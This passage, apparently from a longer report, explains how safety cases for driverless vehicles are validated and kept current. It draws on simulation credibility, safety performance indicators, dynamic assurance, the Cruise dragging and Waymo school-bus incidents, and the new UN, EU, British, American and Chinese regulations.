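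Both figures could be wrong, and another million simulated runs would not correct either one. Five events are compatible with a true average between 1.6 and 11.7, so the estimate could be anywhere from one collision per 43 million km to one per 309 million km. If the simulated tyres grip too well and the van would actually hit the child in 1% of cases, the fleet would have a collision about every 14 years.

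Simulation can also search for dangerous situations that nobody has listed. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates realistic traffic and lets accidents arise from it. In about 6,000 runs, Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. But the simulator gave the software perfect information about its surroundings, so the test covered only planning and left out the perception errors a full system would also make.

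Developers can replay real accidents too. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but it cannot show whether the software would cause new kinds of crash that human drivers do not, because the reconstructed crashes all involved human drivers.

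On a test track, the tyres, sensors and delays are real, and engineers can repeat the same manoeuvre until they know how much the results vary. But they can stage only a few situations, and a foam dummy on a rail can't hesitate or turn back as a real child might. A track is therefore most useful for measuring the vehicle's physical limits and checking the simulator.

A simulator is credible for a particular claim if, in the conditions the claim covers, its predictions match real measurements that its builders did not use to adjust it. Measurements of braking on a dry track do not validate a simulation of braking on wet cobbles, and an accurate model of the brakes does not show that the simulated camera responds to glare as the real one would. The behaviour of simulated people is the hardest part to check. If the simulated drivers behind the van always brake in time, the van's needless stops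 will look harmless.

The van's engineers could stage 50 of the simulated cases of children running out on a track with a dummy, then compare the stopping distances and when the detector first reports the child. They could also replay recorded near misses from the district and check whether the simulated van does what the real one did. If the simulated van stops half a metre too early on average, they should add half a metre to every simulated stopping distance before counting collisions. They also have to run the same version of the driving software in the simulation and on the real van, and repeat the comparison after any update that affects braking or perception.

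## Keeping the case true after deployment

A safety case describes a vehicle and its surroundings at the time of writing, but both keep changing once the vehicle is in service.

### Why a sound case decays

Each fortnightly software update and each change to the district's streets makes part of the delivery van's evidence out of date. So does a change in traffic, such as when a nearby road closure diverts lorries through the district. People's behaviour changes too. Residents who learn that a van always stops may start stepping out in front of it more often than the developer estimated.

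The operator's habits can also drift. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe "practical drift", in which staff gradually relax precautions to get more work done. Nothing bad happens, so the system seems as safe as before, although its safety margins have shrunk. At the depot, for example, staff might start cleaning the cameras every third day instead of daily.

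A case can go out of date even if the van, the district and the depot all stay the same. Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* lists, among the things a safety argument depends on, the claim that the precautions left out were not reasonably practicable. The Ministry of Defence notes that new technology can make a previously discarded option practicable. If a thermal camera was left out because it cost £8,000 per van at launch, and it now costs £300, that reason no longer holds.

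Defence Standard 00-56 requires contractors to check in-service data for differences between actual operation and the safety case's assumptions, such as a risk well above the estimate or use outside the declared limits. The Ministry of Defence expects much of this analysis to depend on engineering judgment as well as statistics.

### Learning in service, and the objection to it

Since no developer can find every hazard before launch, many accept some uncertainty and state it openly. The van's developer might admit that it has little data on fog, argue that the risk is acceptable at 30 km/h, and raise the limit only when data from enough foggy trips supports it. Loba and colleagues regard field data as a way to fill gaps in what was known at launch. They also insist that the argument must remain valid the whole time the system is in service, so developers cannot rely on later learning in place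 of a valid case at launch.

In a November 2026 study of the European Union's approval rules, Eriksson criticises testing that continues after sale, arguing that it makes the public subjects of a "continuously extended laboratory". Unlike people in a medical trial, who consent and can withdraw, a pedestrian in the van's district has not agreed to take part and can avoid the vans only by staying off the streets.

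A developer could reply that some of the missing knowledge can only be gained on the road, so waiting longer would not supply it. The developer could add that learner drivers also practise among people who never agreed to it, and that keeping the vans in the depot leaves those same people exposed to human drivers. This is a fair defence of a launch if the safety case already shows that the risk is acceptable after allowing for the doubts, but it does not justify launching first and finding out later, and it does not address consent. The operator could partly address consent by publishing the results at which it would stop the vans and by giving someone outside the company the power to stop them.

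### Safety performance indicators

To learn anything in service, the company has to decide beforehand which measurements would count against its safety case. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement with a threshold that shows when a particular claim in the case may be false. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains the wording that UL 4600 now uses. The value has to come from measurement, not theory, and comparing it with the threshold has to bear on a particular claim. Any other performance measurement, however useful, is a key performance indicator (KPI).

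| Measurement | Threshold | Claim | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delivery time | 25 minutes | None | KPI |
| Smoothness in corners | None | None | KPI |
| Share of pedestrians one camera misses | None yet | The detector reports pedestrians in time | KPI until somebody sets a threshold |
| Late pedestrian detections | 1 per 100,000 km | The detector reports pedestrians in time | Leading SPI |
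| Injuries to pedestrians | The agreed limit | The van rarely drives into pedestrians | Lagging SPI |

A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, while a leading indicator is meant to warn of harm before it happens. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, written with Britain's planned regulator in mind, concludes that traffic safety statistics alone are not enough and that a regulator needs both kinds of indicator. UL 4600 also recommends checking one kind against the other, according to Ratiu and colleagues. For example, if late detections fell by half while injuries stayed the same, late detections would be a poor leading indicator.

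A safety performance indicator (SPI) within its threshold does not prove the claim it monitors. For example, a detector could report pedestrians on time but place them a metre from where they are. A large safety case also has too many claims for each to have its own indicator, so some can fail unnoticed.

### Seven late detections

The van's safety case claims at most one late detection per 100,000 km. A detection is late if the detector takes more than 0.7 seconds to report a pedestrian who is in view. In 75 days, the 40 vans cover 300,000 km and the company finds seven late detections. A fleet exactly at the limit would average three over that distance.

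If late detections occur independently, the chance of seven or more when the average is three is

P(X ≥ 7) = 1 − e⁻³(1 + 3 + 3²/2! + … + 3⁶/6!) ≈ 0.034

or about 3%. A fleet exactly at the limit would therefore have such a bad period about once in 30. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.9 to 4.8 per 100,000 km, so the claim could still just be true.

The company should nevertheless act, because the people at risk cannot wait for better statistics.

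1. *Reduce the risk at once.* At 50 km/h the van can still stop for a pedestrian 40 metres ahead if the report comes 0.8 seconds late. At 40 km/h, with the same brakes, it can tolerate a delay of about 1.9 seconds. A lower speed limit therefore buys a good deal of safety within hours.
2. *Check the count.* Engineers watch all seven recordings, in case two of them show the same person or a clock was wrong. They also look for late detections that are missing from the count. A van that never detected somebody has no detection to record, so this requires another sensor or people reviewing samples of video.
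3. *Find the cause.* Suppose five of the seven involved the 12 vans with a new type of camera, which drove 90,000 km of the total. Their rate is 5.6 per 100,000 km, while the other 28 vans are at just under 1. The engineers should confirm this with a test, since among enough ways of grouping seven events, one will look suspicious by chance.
4. *Repair the van and the case.* The company replaces or recalibrates the cameras, and adds the conditions that exposed the problem to its tests. It must not simply raise the limit to three per 100,000 km. A higher limit would need a new argument that the vans still injure few enough people.
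5. *Check the repair.* To show with 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit, the repaired vans have to drive about 300,000 km without a late detection. The 12 vans alone would need 250 days.

The choice of threshold also needs an argument. If the true rate were double the limit, the chance of seven or more late detections in 75 days would be only 39%, so the company would miss the problem more often than not. A lower threshold would catch more problems but raise more false alarms, which are already a nuisance at a threshold of seven. With 30 independent indicators, each with a 3.4% chance of a false alarm, at least one would go off in about 64% of periods even if every rate were exactly at its limit.

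Ratiu and colleagues recommend further monitors, which they call meta-SPIs, to check whether the set of indicators works. One detects when an accident has happened without any warning from the indicators for lower-level claims. Another detects when new violations are arriving before staff have finished analysing the old ones, and a third detects when the same violation has returned after a repair.

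### Connecting the case to live data

In an ordinary safety case, somebody has to notice that seven late detections undermine the claim about the detector, and then work out which other claims depend on it. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed connecting the argument to data from operation, and called the result a dynamic safety case. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises the traditional view as being that an argument was invalid from the start if it has to be updated after operation begins.

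Habli describes a cycle of four activities. Engineers identify the uncertain points in the argument and link each to something measurable. They monitor those measurements, analyse how the results affect their confidence in each claim, and respond by changing the system, the argument or both. Some responses can be automatic. If traffic becomes denser than the argument assumed, a rule can remove every branch of the argument that relied on the assumption. Another can assign an engineer an urgent task to inspect the evidence when confidence in a claim falls too low.

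Denney and Pai, who work at a NASA research centre, have since worked through a numerical example. An aircraft steers itself along the runway using a camera and a neural network, and a backup is supposed to take over if it strays from the centreline. The backup worked in 24 of 32 tests, a success rate of 0.75. In service, staff let the aircraft stray further before the backup takes over, and by the original definition the backup then fails in 4 of 10 uses. Bayesian updating combines the counts, which lowers the estimated success rate to (24 + 6) / (32 + 10), or 0.71. Together with a higher estimate of how often the runway markings are hard to see, this raises the calculated chance of running off the side of the runway by 49%, but the risk stays in the "low" category. When staff also relax the emergency braking, the calculated chance rises to about 15 times the original, above the approved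 level. This increase can be calculated even if no aircraft has left the runway.

The example shows how several small compromises can add up to a large one. It also usefully requires the company to keep counting failures by the original definition even after it relaxes the precaution, because otherwise the data would no longer show the drift. But the indicator in the example allows two failures in ten uses, and a backup exactly as good as in the tests would exceed that limit 47% of the time. The prototype software also passes on only average values, without their uncertainty, which is a serious omission when the data cover only ten uses.

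Research on the idea continues under several names, such as "runtime certification" and "through-life assurance". *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) lists many of these efforts and proposes combining mathematical proof during design, monitoring during operation and structured updates to the argument.

### Updating confidence during operation

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, go further and recalculate confidence in a claim every few frames. Their example is a detector for the traffic cones around roadworks.

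The calculation starts from test results in which the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. These results give an opinion on the claim about its performance, with a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and almost no uncertainty. The researchers then add some uncertainty because the test images may not be representative. In operation, the software examines frames in groups of ten. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a certain distance, and the ten results form a second opinion.

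The update first pools the new evidence with the old, much like adding up counts. It then moves part of the belief into disbelief, in proportion to the violations in the latest group. Confidence therefore rises slowly with good results but falls immediately after a violation.

The penalty can be severe. In an example that leaves out the extra uncertainty, two frames in a group are violations and the share of belief moved equals the group's disbelief, which is 2/12. Pooling alone would leave the belief at about 0.955, but the penalty reduces it to 0.80. Returning to 0.95 would take roughly 7,500 frames without a violation.

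Herd and Heinemann depart from Bayes' rule because they want a prompt reaction, so the result is no longer the probability that the claim is true and is better treated as an alarm level. The threshold can also count violations against a detector that is performing as claimed. When only one cone is in range, a detector that misses 4.3% of cones, as this one did in testing, will violate the threshold in 4.3% of frames.

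The researchers tested the method in a simulator. Belief fell when the detector missed partly hidden cones, and recovered slowly. In a short night-time drive, some uncertainty remained because there was little data. These results show that the calculation behaves as intended, but not that a fall in confidence predicts accidents. The simulator also supplied the true position of every cone, which a van on a street does not have. The method assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, although missed detections tend to come in runs. The researchers list this as a problem they still have to fix.

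### Cruise in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street against the signal, then drove away. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, the car moved off again to pull over and dragged her some 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

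In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The car had misclassified the collision as a side impact and was moving to reach a minimal risk condition. It might have continued for up to 30 metres if it had not detected wheel slip. One of its cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The investigators found no hardware or software fault.

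In a safety case for such a car, the failed claim would be that pulling over after a collision reduces risk. That is true only if the car has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it, before it moves.

Counting injuries would not have shown in time that this claim was false. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports the company's estimate that a similar collision could have recurred every 10 million to 100 million miles, and Cruise had driven just over 5 million. At that rate, the same flaw would have led to about 3 to 27 such collisions over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has since driven.

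Leading indicators would have had a better chance. The car stopped tracking the woman reliably two seconds before it hit her, although she was only metres away. Cruise's cars presumably lost track of nearby pedestrians much more often than they ran them over, so Cruise could have counted such cases. Earlier, the car had more than doubled its speed while she was walking across its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman thinks this may have broken a California traffic rule, and such behaviour is easy to find in a driving log.

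Cruise's response failed too. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what was happening, yet the company at first classed the crash as minor. A message that the car had moved with the woman underneath reached the company's crisis channel only at 3:45 the next morning. Drills that measured how long such news took to reach the safety team might have revealed this weakness.

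By the time Cruise met regulators later that day, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) published, found that staff had meant to let the full video "speak for itself" and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Internet problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly. City police, fire and transport officials did see it and discussed the dragging. Journalists saw only a version that left out the dragging, and Cruise's first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, also omitted it.

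California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. It said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead anyone, but it interviewed no regulators. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favourably as possible.

In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that all of them had the defect. NHTSA quotes the company's explanation that the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

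### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo car going around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. By late November the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo said it had updated its software. Waymo recalled the software in just over 3,000 vehicles in December. The district reported more cases after the recall, and the NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026.

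The claim that failed here is that the car obeys the law at a stopped school bus. An indicator that counted illegal passes could have shown the failure within weeks, because cars meet school buses every school day and 19 violations in one city are enough to detect. A count of crashes or injuries would have stayed at zero.

The source of the data matters as much as the threshold. If the software fails to recognise that a bus is loading, the car's own log may record an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre. The Austin district had cameras on its buses, so its count was independent of Waymo's software. An operator checking whether its cars obey a rule should therefore arrange to get reports from the people the rule protects. Ratiu and colleagues' monitor for ineffective repairs is meant to catch cases like the five that followed the first update.

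### Arguing for a software update

With Cruise's updated software, its cars would stay where they were after a similar collision (Krisher, 2023, *GM’s Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to update software*). That supports the claim about people under the car, but a stationary car can block a fire engine. Koopman suspects that criticism of cars stranded in traffic had encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly. The safety argument for an update therefore has to cover more than the problem the update fixes.

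Updating the safety case after a change begins with an impact analysis, which traces the change through the case to find every claim it could affect. *Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases* (Ankit, Khoshmanesh and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for identifying the affected areas. Suppose the van's developer retrains the pedestrian detector to reduce needless stops. This affects the claims about needless braking and about detecting pedestrians, as well as the claim about reaction time if the new network runs more slowly. Retraining can change the detector's output for any image, so the developer cannot limit the new tests to the images that caused the needless stops. Ratiu and colleagues point out that UL 4600 also requires the developer to consider whether the indicators need to change.

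Regression evidence shows that the new version can still do what the old one could. The developer runs both on the same tests and compares the results case by case, because a better total can hide new failures. Suppose the old detector missed 60 of 12,000 pedestrians and the new one misses 50. The new detector may have found 40 of the original 60 but missed 30 that the old one detected. If most of those 30 are children, the developer should not release the update.

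Stored tests contain only situations that somebody has already recorded. To test the new version on other situations, the developer can run it on all 40 vans in "shadow mode", in which it processes live data but does not control the van. In a fortnight the fleet covers 56,000 km without exposing anybody to the new software's mistakes. Shadow mode cannot test how other people would react to the new version's driving, because the old version is still in control.

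In a staged release, the new version then drives a few vans before the rest receive it. If it has a serious flaw, two vans will do about a twentieth of the harm that the whole fleet of 40 would do in the same time. But two vans cover only 2,800 km in a fortnight. The new version would have to be about 100 times worse than the limit to have a 95% chance of producing even one late detection over that distance, compared with about five times worse in shadow mode on the whole fleet. A fortnight without a late detection on two vans is therefore good evidence against a gross error, but almost no evidence that the update meets the limit.

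Before the release begins, the developer should set the conditions for expanding it from two vans to ten and then to 40, because at that point nobody has a reason to explain away a bad result. An urgent repair may justify shorter stages, since the old version endangers people until it is replaced. The operator can lower the speed limit in the meantime. The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to remove such temporary measures once the permanent repair is in place, so the developer also has to show that the van is safe without them.

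## Who judges a safety case, and what the law requires

The developer of the delivery van writes and updates its safety case and chooses most of the evidence, but someone else has to decide whether to believe the case. In many countries, that will soon be a government authority applying rules that a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026. In the United States, no federal official has to read a safety case before a driverless vehicle goes into service.

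### What an assessor can find out

An assessor looks for gaps in the argument, checks the evidence, and compares the documents with the vehicles. An assessor could notice while reading that the van's safety case has no claim about children running out from between parked cars, but would have to visit the depot to learn that staff had stopped cleaning the cameras daily.

No assessor has time to check all the evidence in a safety case. Suppose the van's case contains 200 pieces of evidence, five of which have serious faults, and the assessor examines 20 chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one of the five is about 41%. The assessor would have to examine 90 pieces to raise that chance to 95%. Assessors therefore do better to concentrate on the evidence that supports the most claims, such as the van's braking tests.

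Checking the submitted evidence cannot reveal what the developer left out. If the engineers ran a test four times and reported only the best result, every document in the case could still be accurate. The engineers also know which designs they abandoned and which colleagues had doubts. An assessor with a few weeks will never know as much as people who have worked on the van for years, but can learn more by asking for complete test logs, interviewing junior engineers separately, and choosing some tests the developer does not know about in advance.

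Assessors are independent if they do not judge their own work and lose nothing by giving a bad verdict. How much separation this requires is disputed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a lobby for carmakers and their suppliers, wants the UN rules to accept reviewers from inside the company if they are organisationally separate from the developers, as ISO 26262 does. It argues that outsiders would have trouble getting proprietary information and that there may be too few qualified ones. Both problems are real, but an internal reviewer has the same conflict of interest as an in-house assessor under UL 4600. Internal review seems useful as preparation for an outside assessment, but a poor replacement for it.

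The Alliance also wants assessors not to be influenced by what they learned from a competitor's system. This protects trade secrets but could reduce safety. If an assessor learns from one company that wet tram rails confuse its cameras, the assessor should ask the next company about tram rails, and can do so without revealing whose cameras failed or how they work.

### What the UN rules require in a safety case

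WP.29, the forum where governments agree on common vehicle regulations, adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (the GTR) and UN Regulation No. 185 (R185), which have largely the same technical content. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces the session reports, the co-chair of the drafting group said that both rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management system and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

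The manufacturer has to argue that its automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The table lists the main contents of the safety case, drawn from the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the Alliance's comments on the draft, and the paragraphs of R185 quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*.

| Part | What the manufacturer provides | Example for the van |
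|---|---|---|
| System description | What the system does, and the places, roads, weather, light and traffic in which it operates | The map of the district, the 50 km/h limit and the exclusion of snow |
| Safety concept | How the manufacturer identifies hazards and scenarios, and how the system responds to them | What the van does if its main computer fails |
| Argument | Claims, with the reasoning and evidence that support them | The tree from C1 downwards |
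| Test plans | How the manufacturer selects scenarios, and its targets for covering the operational design domain | A minimum number of scenarios with rain at night |
| Independent review | A review of the case by somebody independent | A report from engineers who did not work on the van |

The scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations that need prompt action to avoid a crash or make it less severe, and system failures. The manufacturer must also consider conditions at and beyond the edges of the domain. A late amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require the manufacturer to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

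R185 treats real-world driving as one of three sources of test results, along with simulation and test tracks. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring test coverage, writes that miles driven do not count as evidence under R185. The paragraphs it quotes do not support this. They do require "reasonable coverage" of foreseeable conditions, but the manufacturer proposes the method, metrics and targets. UL 4600 gives developers similar freedom. Under R185, however, an approval authority can reject the target as too low.

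### Requirements that no evidence can fully meet

Some of the UN requirements are absolute. According to Sidley, the draft GTR states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". A safety case cannot prove this, because its evidence can only show that such collisions are rare. The Alliance objects that dirty sensors, unpredictable people and the laws of physics make the requirement unachievable. It prefers to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk.

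The Alliance makes a similar objection to the requirement that the system drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, since nobody has defined a measurable baseline. The objection is fair, but the Alliance's preferred wording, "unreasonable risk", has no numerical threshold either. The assessor would still have to make the same judgment, and the law would lose the comparison the public is most likely to understand.

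The draft also requires the vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it otherwise. This rule would have prohibited the manoeuvre in which the Cruise car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. The Alliance replies that there may be no such agent nearby in many parts of the United States. The safety case would therefore need an argument about how quickly somebody can reach a van that has stopped in a dangerous place.

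### The audit, the assessment and the confirmatory tests

Under the UN rules, the authority or the technical organisation it appoints examines the manufacturer as well as the vehicle. It audits the safety management system, meaning the organisation, processes and responsibilities a company uses to control safety. That system must cover the manufacturer's suppliers and the vehicle's whole life, including after sale. For the van, an auditor might take one late detection from the log and check who was told about it, how long they took to act and whether anybody updated the safety case.

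The Alliance complains that the draft didn't specify how often audits take place or what qualifications auditors need. It also argues, correctly, that regulating a company's processes doesn't set a minimum level of safety. However, the van gets new software every fortnight, and no authority could examine each version in depth, so an authority's confidence in later versions has to rest partly on the company that releases them.

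The authority also assesses the test environments, including the simulators, and then the safety case. Under R185, assessors check whether the combined results from simulation, track and road tests are enough to support the claims. Weak results from one kind of test can therefore be acceptable if results from another kind make up for them.

The authority uses confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's evidence. In the draft GTR, they take place "at the option of the Contracting Party", meaning each country decides whether to have them. They can take place on a track or on real roads. The Alliance points out that the draft did not define the scenarios precisely, and suggests auditing the manufacturer's own tests instead.

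A few such tests prove very little about safety by themselves. If the van passes 20 independent tests that resemble its normal work, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (with 95% confidence). The tests are much more useful for checking the developer's predictions. If the developer's simulator predicts that the van will stop 3 metres short of a dummy and the van actually stops 1 metre short, that single run gives the assessor reason to doubt thousands of simulated results. An audit of the manufacturer's records would not provide the same check, because the manufacturer would have chosen the tests.

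The Alliance's broadest objection is that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the GTR calls for. The Alliance also notes that the draft set no deadline for decisions and no procedure for appeals. If the Alliance is right about capacity, the first approvals will deserve less trust than their legal status suggests. Governments could respond by hiring more specialists or by initially approving only small fleets in simple surroundings.

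### Reports after approval

Manufacturers have to monitor their vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. They also send periodic reports. Each vehicle carries a data recorder, and the manufacturer has to make the recorded data available in standard formats, with the information needed to interpret it. This gives investigators evidence that only the developer would otherwise have.

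The draft GTR defined "significant" and "critical" occurrences separately. Its injury threshold depended on medical attention, which the Alliance fears could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. Its damage threshold depended on whether a vehicle had to be towed, which can happen to a driverless vehicle after a slight knock to a sensor. The Alliance prefers the thresholds in the existing American crash-reporting order. Low thresholds produce more paperwork, but they reveal problems sooner.

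Thresholds based on injury or damage would still have missed Waymo's school bus violations, so regulators are also looking at leading indicators. A European Commission study, one of the UN working papers that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the SHRP2 database. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, which means that a randomly chosen crash would score as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. Because crashes are rare, most alarms from either measure would still come from ordinary driving.

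### How the two texts bind different countries

The GTR and R185 belong to different treaties, which suit different ways of regulating vehicles. The EU uses type approval, in which an authority examines and approves a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the standards, and the government can investigate and order recalls afterwards.

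R185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise one another's type approvals. A United Nations (2026) depositary notice dated 30 July gives governments six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, R185 will become law when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. A country that objects does not have to apply R185 even if it becomes law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had put entry into force at about a month after the June vote, but the notice sets the legal timetable.

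The GTR falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States and China, but has no direct force in any country. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start a process for bringing some or all of a new GTR into its national rules. A party that decides it cannot do so tells WP.29 why in writing. Parties may also keep or adopt stricter rules.

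Mutual recognition saves a manufacturer from repeating the same approval in dozens of countries, but it makes each country depend on the others' assessors. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether a clause on the competence of approval authorities also applied to those that receive another country's approval. Britain's representative answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. A town may therefore get vans whose safety case only a foreign authority has examined. Even if that authority was competent, somebody still has to check that the town's streets resemble the environment described in the safety case.

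### The unfinished guidance

Words such as "reasonable" and "sufficient" leave a lot to interpretation, so a UN working party has written a guidance document to accompany both texts. It covers the structure of the safety case, audits, monitoring and the kinds of evidence that can meet each requirement. The latest version went to WP.29 in November 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) records a plan for possible adoption in March 2027, about two months after R185 is due to take effect. Some governments wanted the document earlier, while others feared a faster timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

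The guidance will not be binding, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide that also follows the UN work. Two authorities could therefore still reach different decisions about the same case. A new series of workshops, which began in October, lets governments and industry compare how they apply the rules.

Changes to the rules themselves will take longer. Seven parties, including China, the EU and the United States, proposed in November that a drafting group produce its first amendments by January 2028 and a final round by January 2029. Japan wants the group to consider end-to-end driving because it is concerned that nobody can see how an end-to-end model reaches a decision, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. Until the rules change, a manufacturer of an end-to-end system has to meet requirements that contain nothing specific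 to its technology.

The international motoring federation FIA supports the rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes them as the beginning of a regulatory framework, not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

### Europe, Britain, America and China

The position of each at the start of December 2026 was as follows.

| | Does the law require a safety case? | Who reads it? | Can the public read it? |
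|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | It requires equivalent documentation, and R185 will require a case by name | The approval authority and its technical service | No general right |
| Great Britain | The Act leaves the details to regulations | The government, when it authorises a vehicle | For trials, an official code asks for an abridged version |
| United States | Not under federal law | Nobody in the federal government has to | Only what companies choose to publish |
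| China | Yes, from 1 July 2027 for new types | Inspectors, as part of type approval | The standard requires information for users, but the file goes to inspectors |

The EU had detailed rules before the UN did. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the type approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. A manufacturer must document its system for the authority and show that it has a safety management system. Once R185 is in force, EU authorities will also be able to grant and recognise approvals under it. The two routes require much of the same evidence, so a developer could probably use one set for both.

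In Great Britain, approving a vehicle and deciding that it can drive itself are separate steps. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. A company then takes legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The secretary must take account of a Statement of Safety Principles, which the government issued as a draft for consultation in 2026.

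The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case, but the Act leaves the contents of an application to regulations. It addresses the developer's advantage in knowledge by making it a crime for a company to give false information relevant to safety or to withhold such information. This makes hiding a log risky even when an assessor cannot search them all. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent new ones, without assigning blame.

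Under the government's code of practice for trials on British roads, organisations should publish an abridged safety case. The code is not law, and an abridged case may omit the most contested evidence. But residents of the van's district could still use it to learn the developer's acceptance criterion, which UL 4600 does not require anyone to disclose.

The US federal government helped draft the GTR and asked for public comments on it in January 2026. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt it into law. Federal vehicle standards have to be objective and concern the vehicle's performance, whereas a safety case is a document that somebody has to judge. The Alliance therefore recommends that any American requirement be a separate regulation on documents and records, with audits instead of approval before launch, which it says NHTSA has no legal power to require.

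That proposal would be much better than having no requirement, and it would fit American law. But an audit after launch may find a bad argument only when the vehicles are already on the streets. NHTSA wrote in January 2025 that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards in this field "do not yet exist", which makes it harder to defend not requiring a safety argument.

The agency has since chosen a voluntary approach. On 31 July 2026 it opened a consultation on new guidance for automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027 and may be extended. Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. It would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

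The Alliance also fears that because American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, opponents could use safety analyses as admissions of fault. If the van's engineers find that their detector misses 3% of children, a good safety case has to include that figure, but the company's lawyers might prefer that nobody wrote it down. The Alliance asks for protection against such use. Complete protection would also prevent an injured family from learning what the company knew, so a narrower rule might be better, such as one that protects engineers' recorded doubts but not test results.

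China has made the firmest commitment of the four. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, the government published the mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 on 30 July 2026. It covers passenger and goods vehicles at Level 3, where a person has to take over when prompted, and at Level 4, where the system reaches a safe stop by itself. The delivery van would be Level 4. The standard takes effect for new vehicle types on 1 July 2027 and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, for all types a year later.

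Inspectors will audit the company's safety file, commission third-party tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and review the company's ability to manage safety. IGARR's *China* (2026), a summary of the standard's text before its final issue, lists a new chapter on checking the safety file and a revised appendix on the file itself. The 2024 version of the standard was only a recommendation.

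A Chinese delegate told the UN working party that China's national rule builds on the draft GTR but adds more detailed provisions. Under one of these, which gives the assessor something definite to test, a Level 4 system that cannot continue must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

The standard requires manufacturers to explain the system's limits to users through manuals, websites and displays in the vehicle. This helps passengers, but it doesn't inform pedestrians about the evidence in the safety file. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes a draft traffic law of August 2026 that would add another check. A qualified testing institution would have to confirm that an automated vehicle obeys the traffic rules before the manufacturer could get permission to produce or import it. Few vehicles have yet faced these requirements.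 Cheng (2026), in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, reports that China gave conditional approval to two Level 3 models in 2025.

### Autonomous systems in British defence

The Ministry of Defence is both the customer and, in effect, the authority for its own equipment. The ministry's accountable person, not the contractor, makes the final decision about the risk. The manufacturer of a driverless supply truck could argue that the truck is safe to use on a base, but it could not accept the remaining risk on behalf of the soldiers working there.

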